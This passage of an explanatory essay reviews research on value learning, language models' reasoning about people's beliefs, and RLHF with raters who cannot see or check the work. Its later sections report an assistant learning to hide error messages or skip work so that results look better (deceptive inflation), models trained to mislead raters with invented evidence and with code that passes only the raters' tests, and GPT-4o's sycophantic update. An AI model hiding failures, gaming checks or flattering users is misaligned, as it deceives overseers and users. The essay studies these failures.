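The last experiment used recordings of ten human players, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a program to imitate the players' combined behaviour. They then gave the learner a series of behavioural models, starting with a nearly perfect player and mixing in more and more of the imitation. The closer the model came to the imitation, the more accurately the learner inferred the position of the landing pad. Small errors in the model never caused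 huge errors in the estimate.

This is encouraging, but the test was easy. Each new model moved directly towards the right answer, whereas researchers trying to improve a model of human behaviour don't know which direction that is. They might correct one bias and leave another that had been cancelling it out. The learner also had only one number to estimate in every experiment.

### Why the two results differ

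The example of the two patients helps explain how both sets of theorems can be true. The learner must infer two numbers for each patient, the value of success and the value of failure, but a choice about one operation reveals only a combination of them. No single pair of values fits best, so Hong and colleagues' first assumption fails and their limit doesn't apply.

Now suppose the learner is given the fact that failure is worth −4.1 to patient A, but still wrongly assumes that she knows the true success rate. It solves 0.5 × value − 0.5 × 4.1 = 1 for the value of success and gets 6.1, close to the true value of 5.9. With only one unknown, a small mistake about her beliefs leads to a small mistake about her values, as in Hong and colleagues' experiments.

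The same extra information doesn't prevent a mistake about patient B. If the learner knows that failure is worth −101 to her, it infers that success is worth 103. This is only 4% above the true value of 99, but the learner still wrongly concludes that she should have the operation. Relative to the values involved, the error is small by Hong and colleagues' measure, but it is as large as possible by STARC.

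Hong and colleagues measure the error in θ because nobody can say in advance how an assistant will use the reward function, and some environments greatly magnify small errors. They acknowledge that better measures exist. Skalse and Abate criticise measuring the error in θ. They also criticise the assumption of a single best answer, which they say fails in most real cases, and object that Hong and colleagues don't establish how often the second assumption holds.

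Skalse and Abate's criticisms are fair, but their theorems don't establish how often real people have values like patient B's. Together, the results suggest that small errors are most manageable when designers already know most of what a person cares about and the decision isn't close. A learner that has to discover a person's values from scratch, or advise on a close decision with high stakes, needs a much more accurate model of what the person believes. The reward function also has to include everything important, and the person's behaviour may not reveal that something is missing.

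### Good predictions, wrong values

Designers often check a model by testing its predictions on held-out data, which was not used in training. In Skalse and Abate's framework, this test can't detect the errors, because R_H reproduces the person's behaviour exactly. The learner that was wrong about patient B would predict that 73% of people like her choose the operation, and it would be right while they kept their false belief. If a doctor told them the true success rate, only 27% would choose it. The learner would still predict 73%, because it models them as having known the true rate all along.

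Steinhardt and Evans explain why, when predictions are imperfect, choosing the most accurate model of a person can make the inferred values worse. They imagine someone who does boring work for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring work will predict 99 of the 100 days correctly. A model that has the goal exactly right but makes two mistakes about how the person pursues it will predict only 98. Choosing by accuracy would therefore favor the first model, which is completely wrong about what the person wants.

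Testing on held-out data would lead to the same choice. If the test consists of other people doing the same kind of work for the same kind of goal, the model that assumes they enjoy the work will again be right 99% of the time. Its mistake becomes obvious only when the situation changes, for example when somebody offers a shortcut to the goal and the model predicts that the person will carry on with the boring work.

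A more sensitive test scores each model by the probability it gives to what really happens, usually by adding up the logarithms of those probabilities. Suppose the model that assumes enjoyment gives boring work a 99% chance every day, and the person does boring work on 99 days out of 100. Its score is 99 × log 0.99 + log 0.01 = −5.6. A model that has the right goal but is less certain about the details, and gives a 94% probability to what the person really does each day, scores 100 × log 0.94 = −6.2. This score is worse, even though the second model never gives a low probability to what happens.

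Steinhardt and Evans consider the objection that real behaviour is richer than this. For example, the way someone studies might show that they are preparing for an exam rather than reading for pleasure, which would give the correct model an advantage. They reply that similar hopes have disappointed researchers before. In linguistic theory, sentences have a tree-like structure, yet language models that treated text as a simple sequence of words predicted it better than models built around the trees. The structure affected too few predictions to make up for the tree-based models' other weaknesses.

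The records may also leave out the outcome a person was working toward. A website can record a student reading course notes every evening, but it probably won't record the exam or the internship that followed. Many datasets contain brief observations of a large number of people, which makes it hard to tell whether two people have different goals or are at different stages of the same plan. If the outcome is missing, a model that assumes people enjoy boring work will predict all the recorded behavior correctly.

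A person's limited memory can mislead an AI system in a similar way. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who keeps forgetting their passwords and has to reset them. A system that inferred the person's goals from their typing might conclude that they intended to keep resetting passwords, and it would often predict the next reset correctly.

They suggest finding the predictions that depend most on a person's values and focusing on getting those right. For the person with the boring job, this would mean giving more weight to day 100, or to what happens when a shortcut appears. Designers would need some idea of the person's goal to find these predictions.

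Testing a model in new situations isn't always enough either. Steinhardt and Evans extend the smoker example with Bob, who would keep smoking even if a completely effective treatment were available, perhaps because he is in denial about the risks. A model in which Bob values smoking would predict his behavior correctly even in situations nobody has tried. People reject that model because of what they know about addiction, but Steinhardt and Evans doubt that anyone can easily turn that knowledge into formal assumptions for a learner.

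## Do language models allow for what a person did not know?

People know a lot about addiction that is hard to turn into a formal model of Bob, but much of it is written down. Large language models learn from text, so they may have picked up some of it. They also constantly have to interpret people, because anyone who asks a chatbot for help may be wrong about the problem.

### Gambles and bags of sweets

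In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) gave two tasks to five language models from 2024, including OpenAI's GPT-4o. In the first, the models predicted which of two options people would choose, such as $5 for certain or a 60% chance of $10. The second option pays $6 on average, but someone who dislikes risk may still take the $5. The researchers had records of people's real choices for 9,831 problems like this.

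When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, it predicted that people would take the option with the higher expected value in 97% of the problems. Its predictions correlated with expected value at 0.94, compared with 0.48 for people's real choices. Its predictions correlated with those choices at only 0.61. When Liu and colleagues asked it to predict what monkeys would choose, its answers were less rational and closer to what people had chosen.

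Models that answered without first reasoning made a different mistake. The best description Liu and colleagues found of GPT-4 Turbo's answers was that the model sometimes assumed people weighed the odds correctly and sometimes ignored the odds completely.

The second task used Jern and colleagues' 47 cards, each showing a person's choice of one bag of sweets or one set of electric shocks. The models compared the cards two at a time, judging which choice was stronger evidence that the person liked sweet X or could tolerate shock X. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o's ranking of the cards correlated with people's at 0.97 for sweets and 0.87 for shocks. Without that reasoning, the correlations were 0.65 and 0.51.

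This agreement doesn't show that either ranking is right, because there was no record of what the choosers liked. People and GPT-4o may agree because both assume that others choose rationally. Liu and colleagues cite earlier research in which people predicted that others would be less affected by risk than they were. If a person and a language model both make this assumption, the person will think the model's interpretation is right even when it is wrong. The readers of the Castro essays would probably have approved of an assistant that shared their mistake.

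Liu and colleagues didn't ask people to predict choices in the same gambles, so it isn't clear whether GPT-4o overestimates rationality more than people do. The models are also several generations old. Neither task involves ignorance, since the people choosing could see the odds or the contents of every bag.

### Requests that rest on a mistake

*BASIS* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 390 cases in which a user asks for the wrong thing because of a false belief. In one example, a programmer gets an error message saying that Python can't find a package, which is a bundle of ready-made code. He thinks the package is missing and asks an assistant to reinstall it. The package is already installed, but his program is running in a separate Python environment that can't use it, so reinstalling it would not fix the error.

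The cases cover software, education, culture and personal preferences. Ruan and colleagues started from existing datasets and used a language model to write the false beliefs and requests. The models under test had to work out what the user believed, describe the user's relevant background and propose a solution. Another language model marked the answers against a checklist, and its marks agreed with human experts' marks on 83 to 87% of a sample.

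In one version of the test, the three questions were separate, so nothing prompted a model to think about the user's beliefs while it was solving the problem. In the other, a single prompt told the model to infer the user's belief and background and then use them in its solution. These are the average scores out of 100 across the four subjects:

| Model | User's belief, asked separately | Solution, asked separately | Solution, told to infer the belief first | The same, with ten turns of earlier conversation |
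|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46 | 24 | 37 | 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46 | 33 | 38 | 69 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 56 | 42 | 48 | 62 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 45 | 20 | 31 | 62 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 29 | 14 | 16 | 42 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 26 | 5 | 11 | 28 |

Telling a model to consider the user's beliefs improved its solutions in 22 of the 24 combinations of model and subject. One exception was Claude Sonnet 5, whose score on personal preferences fell from 32 to 27. A general instruction to think step by step helped much less. With it, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 26, two points more than with no instruction.

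Ruan and colleagues also gave the models the user's true belief and background, which generally led to better solutions. Beliefs and backgrounds from unrelated cases made the solutions worse. This is good evidence that the content of the belief matters, not just the extra prompting.

In one case, a cook tries to dissolve sesame paste in boiling water because she thinks it works like a stock cube. InternLM suggested adding egg yolk or cornstarch to make it mix. GPT-5 explained that the paste didn't belong in the pot and suggested a better way to prepare it. InternLM's advice might have made the paste mix into the water without producing the meal she wanted.

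The models scored low without earlier conversation partly because they had little information. A request alone may not reveal that the user is mistaken, and ten turns of conversation can also contain clues about the real problem. A more serious limitation is that every user in the test has a false belief, so a model could do well by doubting every request. Ruan and colleagues also examined real conversations between programmers and coding agents, and judged about 47% of the programmers' instructions to be incomplete or incorrect. The agents noticed the problem and adapted in only 19% of those cases. But slightly more than half of the instructions had no such problem, and an assistant would have been wrong to doubt them.

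### Keeping track of who knows what

Most tests of theory of mind in language models consist of a question about a short story. For example, Alice puts a ball in a box, Bob leaves, and Alice moves the ball to a basket. The model must then say where Bob will look for the ball. A model can correctly answer "the box" without having a consistent picture of what Bob knows.

*OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026) tested that by asking models to list the facts of a story and everything each character believed. In the paper's illustration, Bob leaves before Alice moves a ball from the box to the basket. A model says that Bob will look in the box, but it also lists him as believing that Alice thinks the ball is in the basket, which he has no reason to believe.

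Across 895 stories, the models recovered the facts more reliably than the characters' beliefs. They were right only 56 to 75% of the time about whether a belief was private to one character, shared by some or known to all. Some models answered every question about a story correctly but still credited a character with knowing about something that happened while they were away. Of the nine models that did both tasks, Gemma 3 27B came second at listing facts and beliefs but last at answering questions.

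The scores for these lists depend heavily on which model marks them. Bawatneh and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write the reference lists and GPT-5 to compare the tested models' lists with them. When they replaced GPT-5 with another model, the scores rose by 14 to 19 points, but the ranking of the tested models hardly changed. The tested models date from 2024 and 2025.

Gong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, looked for the causes of wrong answers by reading what models wrote while working them out. They describe five types of error:

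- The model attributes its own knowledge to a character, or answers from the wrong character's point of view.
- It loses track of who saw what. In one example, it updates Owen's belief about an object that somebody moved after he had left.
- It treats what a character says as a fact that everyone now knows.
- It relies on something that isn't in the story.
- It forces the story into a familiar pattern, for example by treating an ordinary conversation as a negotiation.

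The first two are the most relevant to value learning. The naive learner in the lunch example made the same mistake. It had the information that shop Y was open, so it assumed the woman knew this too.

Gong and colleagues also compared models that reason at length before answering with models that don't. The reasoning models did better on one of three sets of questions and worse on another, and had mixed results on the third. The third set, HiToM, includes questions about what one character thinks another thinks, up to four levels deep. OpenAI's o3 scored 84% on HiToM with the least reasoning effort and 69% with the most.

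This may not mean that extra thought makes models worse at understanding people. Gong and colleagues limited answers to 2,048 tokens (the short pieces of text that language models produce) where they could, or roughly 8,000 characters of English. The errors of another reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, were concentrated in responses of 8,000 to 10,000 characters, so some of those responses may have reached the limit before the model finished answering.

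### The curse of knowledge

Psychologists use the term "curse of knowledge" for the difficulty of setting aside what you know when thinking about someone who knows less. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) tested for it by having models play characters in a game. In one scene, the model's character overhears two mechanics say in Spanish that they have hidden a mirror in the warehouse. The character doesn't understand Spanish, and a companion asks what the mechanics said. Many models had the character mention the mirror and the warehouse.

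Zhang wrote two versions of each scene, with a different hidden fact in each. A reply that mentioned the fact from the other version must have been a guess, so Zhang subtracted the rate of these replies from the rate of replies that mentioned the right fact. Across 11 models that anyone can download, characters used what was said in a language they didn't know 67 percentage points more often than guessing would explain. The figure was 72 points for speech they couldn't hear.

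When Zhang asked directly whether the character had understood the speech, ten of the 11 models answered correctly for at least 87% of the scenes. In the scenes where models answered correctly, they still had the character reveal the secret 68 percentage points more often than guessing would explain.

Most of the six commercial models did much better. In the main tests, the figure never exceeded one point for GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash or Grok 4.7. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did worst, at 26 points when the scene listed only the languages the character spoke, but its figure fell to 3 when Zhang allowed it more reasoning. Models can therefore avoid the mistake, although some do so less reliably than these results suggest. When Zhang changed the layout and wording of scenes with speech the character couldn't hear, the figure for Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 0 to 21.

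The most reliable remedy was to remove the secret from the model's input and leave only what the character could observe. In a set of scenes that also included hidden actions and private messages, this cut the average for the downloadable models from 61 points to zero. Telling the models to first list what the character could perceive worked only when the list left out the secret.

Playing a character in a game differs from working out what a user wants, and Zhang suggests that the models may be imitating fiction, which often translates foreign speech for the reader. But the mistake would matter to a learner that used a language model to predict what someone with a particular false belief would do. If the model's own knowledge affected the prediction, the learner would expect an ignorant person to act like an informed one, and would misread what the person did.

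### Combining language models with inverse planning

Inverse planning keeps what a person believes separate from what is true, but somebody has to specify the possible beliefs and goals. Hybrid systems use a language model to specify these possibilities and to estimate how likely each action would be under each one. An ordinary program then combines the estimates using Bayes' rule.

In *AutoToM*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025) built a system that also chooses which factors to consider, such as a person's goal or what they have seen. Its calculation can be much like the one in the food-truck study, except that the language model estimates each probability.

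One of the test stories is about Kavya, a florist who sees fresh roses in her shop. A monkey then damages them without her knowing, and she starts arranging them in a bouquet for a customer. The question is whether she believes the roses are fresh. AutoToM began with only the state of the roses, what Kavya had seen and what she believed. This information didn't show whether she had seen the damage, so AutoToM gave a probability of 0.50 that she thought the roses were fresh.

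AutoToM then decided whether this was good enough by calculating

score = −(uncertainty about the answer) − 0.02 × number of hidden factors

AutoToM measures uncertainty by entropy, which is 0.693 for an even split between two answers and 0 for certainty. With two hidden factors, the score was −0.693 − 0.04 = −0.733. This was below AutoToM's minimum of −0.693, so it added Kavya's goal and her action. She wanted to make a beautiful bouquet, so she was unlikely to use roses that she knew were damaged. The probability that she thought they were fresh rose to 0.97. Such a shift from an even split requires that she be about 0.97 / 0.03 = 32 times as likely to use the roses if she thinks they are fresh as if she thinks they are damaged. The uncertainty fell to 0.135 and the score rose to −0.195, so AutoToM stopped there.

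Across five sets of questions, AutoToM was right 81% of the time, compared with 63% for GPT-4o, the language model it was built on. A version in which the researchers chose the factors themselves scored 83%. One of the largest gains was on questions about what someone searching an apartment was looking for, where accuracy rose from 32% to 62%. However, AutoToM had to call GPT-4o about 30 times per question.

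Zhang, Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the language model sometimes proposes irrelevant hypotheses or estimates probabilities badly. AutoToM's rule for when to stop could also cause errors in value learning, because it favors confident answers. This makes sense for test questions whose answers are in the story. But after ten lunches at shop X, the best estimate of whether the woman prefers X is close to even odds. AutoToM would then keep changing its explanation, and might settle on one that was more confident but wrong.

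### From beliefs to preferences

In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025) used a similar system, LAIP, to infer preferences. One of their tests resembles the food-truck study. A diner can see an open Chinese restaurant but walks on until he can see whether a Japanese restaurant is open. It is closed, so he goes back and eats Chinese food, even though a Mexican restaurant is also open. This suggests that he likes Japanese food best, then Chinese, then Mexican.

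Of 20 hypotheses about the diner's tastes, LAIP gave this one a probability of 48%. GPT-4o alone gave it 1%, and only 12% when a single prompt told it to work through the reasoning. When the Japanese restaurant was open and the diner turned back anyway, LAIP gave the same hypothesis only 0.3%. Its estimates therefore depended on what the diner had discovered as well as where he ate.

Gelpí and colleagues also tested whether LAIP could allow for a lack of options. In their scenario, Carol wants to book a restaurant for her colleague Alice's birthday and has seen Alice choose food four times. Alice is a simulated person whose true tastes include Thai and Indian food, so inferences about her tastes can be checked. She chose Thai food once. The other three times, she ate something that wasn't among her favourites because she was ill or had few options. GPT-4o alone gave a combined probability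 of 62% to hypotheses that she liked plain or comforting food, and only 5% to those that she liked Thai or Indian food. LAIP raised the 5% to 37%.

LAIP was less successful when people acted on false beliefs. Gelpí and colleagues tested it on 300 questions about what someone was looking for in an apartment. Overall, it answered 67.5% correctly, while GPT-4 alone answered 34%. But when the person was wrong about where things were, LAIP scored only 46.6%, compared with 42.7% for GPT-4 and 76.7% for humans. An earlier hybrid system designed for these questions scored 68%. Most of LAIP's advantage over GPT-4 came from questions in which the person's belief changed partway through, where LAIP scored 80.4% and GPT-4 only 2.7%.

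Even these tests of preferences are much shorter than the records a personal assistant might learn from. Carol saw four of Alice's meals, and most of the other tests are about a single belief in a short story. The stories also tend to include whatever the person doesn't know, such as what the monkey did in Kavya's shop, whereas a year of lunch receipts wouldn't show what the buyer didn't know.

A long record can also make an error worse. If the language model in LAIP never considers that the woman may think Y is closed, more lunches at X will mislead the system just as they misled the naive learner.

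## What do AI systems learn from raters who cannot see or check the work?

Raters can be as badly informed as the woman who thought shop Y was closed, and a system trained on their ratings will learn their mistakes. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) contains an early example. A simulated robot learned through an early form of RLHF, in which a person repeatedly chose between two short video clips of its behaviour. The robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 choices, which took the person less than an hour.

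The method went wrong when a robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball, which made it look like it was grasping the ball. The raters wanted a real grasp, but they couldn't judge depth from a single camera angle, so they picked the clips that seemed to show one. OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help raters judge distance. More ratings of the original clips probably wouldn't have helped, because every rater would have seen the same misleading picture.

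### How good the work looks

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, developed a general theory of this kind of failure. Suppose that s is everything that happened while an AI system was working, G(s) is how much the rater would value it, and o is the part the rater sees. The rater has to guess the rest. If B(s′ | o) is the probability that the rater gives to s′ after seeing o, the work looks as though it is worth

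G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | o) × G(s′)

The rater then compares two pieces of work using the Boltzmann formula, with G_obs as the value of each. Standard RLHF assumes that the rater saw everything, so it uses the same formula with G in place of G_obs. A reward model fitted to the ratings therefore learns G_obs, but the developer treats it as G. Training then favours the behaviour with the highest average G_obs, which is the one that looks best to the rater.

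A rater who knew exactly how the system behaved and reasoned perfectly would value its work correctly on average without seeing any of it. Real raters don't have this knowledge. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that real people don't follow the Boltzmann formula either, but expect the problems to be at least as bad in practice as in their model.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

A rater can value a piece of work too highly or not highly enough, so Lang and colleagues define two errors:

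overestimation = G_obs − G, or 0 if this is negative

underestimation = G − G_obs, or 0 if this is negative

They then compare the behaviour that RLHF produces with the behaviour that is actually best. The RLHF behaviour shows deceptive inflation if it looks better to the rater and causes more overestimation on average. It shows overjustification if it causes less underestimation on average but is actually worth less. The definition of deceptive inflation depends only on how the behaviour affects the rater's estimates, so a system can meet it without intending to deceive anyone.

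Overjustification can be harmful even though it gives the rater a more accurate picture. Lang and colleagues illustrate this with a PhD student who meets an adviser for one hour a week. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest of the meeting planning next steps. If the student instead spends the whole hour proving how much they did, the adviser is better informed, but they have no time left to plan.

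Their main result, Theorem 4.5, applies when the same events always look the same to the rater. If one policy is truly best but doesn't look best, and another looks best but isn't, then the second must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to the first.

The proof is short. For any policy,

how good it looks − how good it is = average overestimation − average underestimation

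The best-looking policy looks better than the truly best one but is worth less, so the left-hand side is larger for it. The right-hand side must be larger too, so overestimation must be higher or underestimation lower. The policy that looks best may also be the best one, so the theorem doesn't imply that RLHF always fails when raters miss something.

### The missing error message

Lang and colleagues illustrate both failures with an assistant that installs software and a rater who sees only a log of messages. The assistant first installs drivers for a graphics chip. It can then stop, or it can try to install CUDA, a package for running programs on the chip, either in the normal way or with an extra instruction that discards any error messages.

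The drivers are worth 1 to the rater. CUDA adds 10 if it installs and subtracts 5 if it fails, and suppose that hiding a failure subtracts 1 more. If the log mentions the drivers but not CUDA, the assistant may have stopped there, which is worth 1. Or it may have hidden a failure, which is worth 1 − 5 − 1 = −5. If the rater gives probability h to a hidden failure, a log like this looks as though it is worth

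(1 − h) × 1 + h × (−5) = 1 − 6h

A failure that appears in the log is worth −4. Hiding a failure therefore looks better than admitting it whenever 1 − 6h is greater than −4, or when h is below 5/6, about 83%. The best choice for the assistant also depends on how likely CUDA is to install:

| Chance that CUDA installs | What the assistant does | True value | How it looks if h = 50% | How it looks if h = 90% |
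|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Stops after the drivers | 1 | −2 | −4.4 |
| 50% | Tries CUDA, shows errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 50% | Tries CUDA, hides errors | 3 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| 10% | Stops after the drivers | 1 | −2 | −4.4 |
| 10% | Tries CUDA, shows errors | −2.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| 10% | Tries CUDA, hides errors | −3.4 | −0.7 | −2.9 |

When CUDA has a 50% chance of installing, the assistant should try to install it and show any errors. A rater with h = 50% isn't suspicious enough and will train the assistant to hide the errors, which is deceptive inflation. A rater with h = 90% will train it to attempt the installation and show any errors.

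When CUDA has only a 10% chance of installing successfully, the assistant should stop after installing the drivers. The less suspicious rater again trains it to hide errors. But the more suspicious rater sees a log with no mention of CUDA and assumes that the assistant hid a failed installation. The assistant therefore learns to attempt an installation that will probably fail, just to show that it isn't hiding anything, a behavior called overjustification.

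In the 10% case, no level of suspicion would teach the assistant to stop. If an attempt with hidden errors fails, it produces the same log as stopping, and if it works, it produces a success message that the rater welcomes. The attempt therefore always looks better to the rater than stopping. Telling raters to be more sceptical can thus replace one bad result with another.

The rater's trust matters in a different way when success produces no message. In another of the paper's examples, installing the NumPy package produces a message only if the installation fails, unless the assistant asks for a long log, which the rater would rather not read. Suppose the installation works half the time and the long log makes the outcome one unit worse for the rater. If the rater sees no message and thinks there is more than a 30% chance that NumPy was installed, the assistant learns not to install it.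 Below 30%, it learns to produce the long log. Skipping the installation is both deceptive inflation and overjustification, because it leads the rater to overestimate work that wasn't done and removes the silent successes that the rater would have underestimated.

Lang and colleagues trained simple simulated assistants on these tasks. The assistants' behaviour changed exactly where the theory predicted in the CUDA example, and with four exceptions in the NumPy example. These tests confirm the calculations, but the raters were simulated too. Lang and colleagues also study what a learner could recover if it knew the raters' beliefs, but standard RLHF does not estimate those beliefs.

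### Three minutes to check an answer

Raters may have all the evidence and still lack the time or skill to use it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* with real people and two small language models, each with about 7 billion parameters. One model answered two-option questions about long passages and argued for its choices. The other wrote short programs to solve difficult problems.

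For the passages, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general comparisons of chatbot answers. For the programs, they had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they imitated how people check code. People in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The researchers therefore rewarded any program that passed the two easiest official tests for its problem, out of an average of 34.

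They then asked people to judge answers from before and after this training, without telling them which was which. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per question, although the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or nearly 4,000 words. Ten students with experience of programming had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Correct judgements earned more money. The table shows how the results changed with training:

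| Task | Rise in approval, in percentage points | Share of judgements that were wrong | Share of wrong answers that people approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, reward model trained on similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After training, people approved more of the model's answers, but the answers were hardly more accurate. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the change wasn't due to different questions.

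The raters were as careful after the model's training as before. They used the full three minutes for the passages in both cases, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. But the trained model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and cited more convincing evidence, some of it invented. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the raters wrote. In one case, the trained model's program passed all of a rater's tests but only 26.8% of the official ones. The model's earlier program for the same task passed 58.3% of the official tests, but its error was easy to spot.

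When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers instead, the models became more accurate and misled people much less often. This suggests that the weak reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

### A later test

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the training on passages was far from realistic. The reward models scored arguments without access to the passage. The model in training was given only the beginning of the passage, and a check using GPT-4o found that 86 to 88% of these shortened passages didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The model could rarely work out the right answer and the reward model couldn't recognise one, so training could reward little except sounding plausible.

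Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model. They used a newer language model, had it reason step by step, and gave both models the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed close to 50%. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance.

According to Chandna and colleagues, the original paper's first author told them that withholding the passage was deliberate, because human judges in an earlier study hadn't seen the whole text either. They reply that those judges had other help in checking the arguments. They didn't repeat the tests with people, and they retrained the model in only one of the three settings. In the programming task, they found that about a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, and they suggest that a tight limit on program length may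 have encouraged dense code.

The people in the original experiment did approve more wrong answers. But the results for passages came from training in which the model could rarely do better than guessing, so they are weak evidence about how much ordinary RLHF misleads people. They fit Lang and colleagues' theory, since a reward model without access to the passage can reward only how good an argument looks. The objection to the programming result is milder, but nobody has yet repeated that experiment with complete problem descriptions.

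*Machine Bullshit* (2025) provides separate evidence that approval can rise while honesty falls. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's answers received the highest satisfaction rating, up 48%. In one of the paper's three sets of tests, the model also produced more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading people with true statements.

### Thumbs up

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

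OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI had found these ratings useful because a thumbs down usually means that something has gone wrong. But users sometimes favour answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

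The same kind of approval then influenced the decision to release the model. Users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released it because of the positive results. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

These users could read the answers they were rating, but they couldn't see what would happen if they followed the advice. Someone who is angry with a friend may be pleased when a chatbot takes their side, then regret sending the message it helped them write. A thumbs up given right away can't reflect that regret, though feedback given afterward could.

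OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but the company called it an early assessment and published no experiment that separated the effect of users' ratings from that of the other changes. The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations, and OpenAI says such memory can make sycophancy worse in some cases.

### Ratings without opinions

Lang and colleagues assume that raters know what they want and are wrong only about what happened. But people also answer questions on which they have no opinion. Political scientists noticed this in the 1960s, when people asked the same survey question months apart often gave answers that seemed almost random. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people rating AI systems do this too.

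They looked for people who had given different scores to the same material in two public datasets. In PRISM, which contains ratings of chatbot answers, they found 44 cases in which someone had scored an identical exchange at least 15 points differently on different occasions. They sorted these cases by their likely cause:

| Likely cause | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No real opinion | 25 | A chatbot's reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 |
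| An opinion made up on the spot | 14 | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
| A faulty measurement, such as a rater not reading carefully | 4 | A reply that only repeated the user's words scored 47 and 1 |
| A real but unsettled opinion | 1 | An answer about people who lead insurrections scored 63 and 85 |

These figures describe only the inconsistent ratings, so they don't imply that most ratings lack an opinion behind them. The causes are the researchers' interpretations, and a person who rated a greeting 10 and then 100 might have been in a different mood the second time or compared it with different answers.

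The second dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful requests to an AI system would be. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of requests that meant the same thing in different words. In 16.7% of cases, the same person's scores for the two versions differed by more than 30 points out of 100. One person gave 100 to a request for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version of it.

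The researchers then tested whether inconsistent raters affect the overall verdict. They repeatedly drew five raters for each request and labelled it harmful if most scored it above 50. The paper reports that dropping the less consistent raters reversed the majority label for 18.6% of requests. According to its appendix, 17 labels changed from those produced by drawing from everyone when only the more consistent half was used, and 11 changed when only the less consistent half was used. Some verdicts therefore seem to have been so close that leaving out either half could reverse them.

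The measure of consistency is also questionable. It compares how much a person's scores vary among requests on one theme, such as privacy, with their variation among random requests. Someone who thought carefully about each request, and found some privacy questions harmless and others dangerous, could count as inconsistent. The more consistent raters also gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average. Dropping the others would make the labels stricter, and might exclude people who sincerely hold more permissive views or differ in other ways the learner can't detect. Ghafouri and colleagues say nobody yet knows whether removing or downweighting inconsistent raters would produce better reward models.

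### Did not see, could not judge or had no view

Suppose that 73 out of 100 raters prefer the longer of two reports on a finished piece of software. With β = 1, a learner that uses the Boltzmann formula will infer that the longer report is worth one unit more to them. But the learner receives the same 73 votes whatever the raters' reasons were. They may like detail. They may have been unable to see whether the software worked and taken the detail as a sign that it did. They may have seen the code but not understood it. Or they may have had no opinion and picked the report that looked more impressive.

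Agreement between raters doesn't help much, because raters can share a mistake, and those with no opinion may all be drawn to longer answers. A developer would have to change something about the task and ask again:

| Reason for the rating | Ask the same question later | Reveal what was hidden | Give more time or expert help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not see | Probably the same answer | The answer may change | Little effect on its own |
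| Could not judge | The same answer if appearances misled the rater, but it may vary if the rater guessed | Little effect if the rater can't interpret it | The answer may change |
| Had no view | The answer often varies | Little effect | Little effect, unless the rater forms an opinion |

These are only tendencies, and the causes can overlap. Repeating questions is fairly cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the questions in a $5,000 project would cost $250. But repetition works best for catching raters who have no settled view. The rater who was sure that the hand had grasped the ball would pass by giving the same answer twice.

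The right response also depends on what the ratings are for. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes between ratings that extend the designers' own judgement, ratings that provide evidence about some fact, and ratings that are decisions raters have the authority to make on the public's behalf. Whether a program works is a question of fact, so a developer can reasonably give more weight to someone who has run it properly. But if raters are representing the public on how blunt a chatbot should be, an expert has no special right to overrule them. Coyne recommends asking about such matters separately instead of collecting one overall preference. In the example of the two reports, raters could answer one question about whether the software works and another about which report they would rather read.

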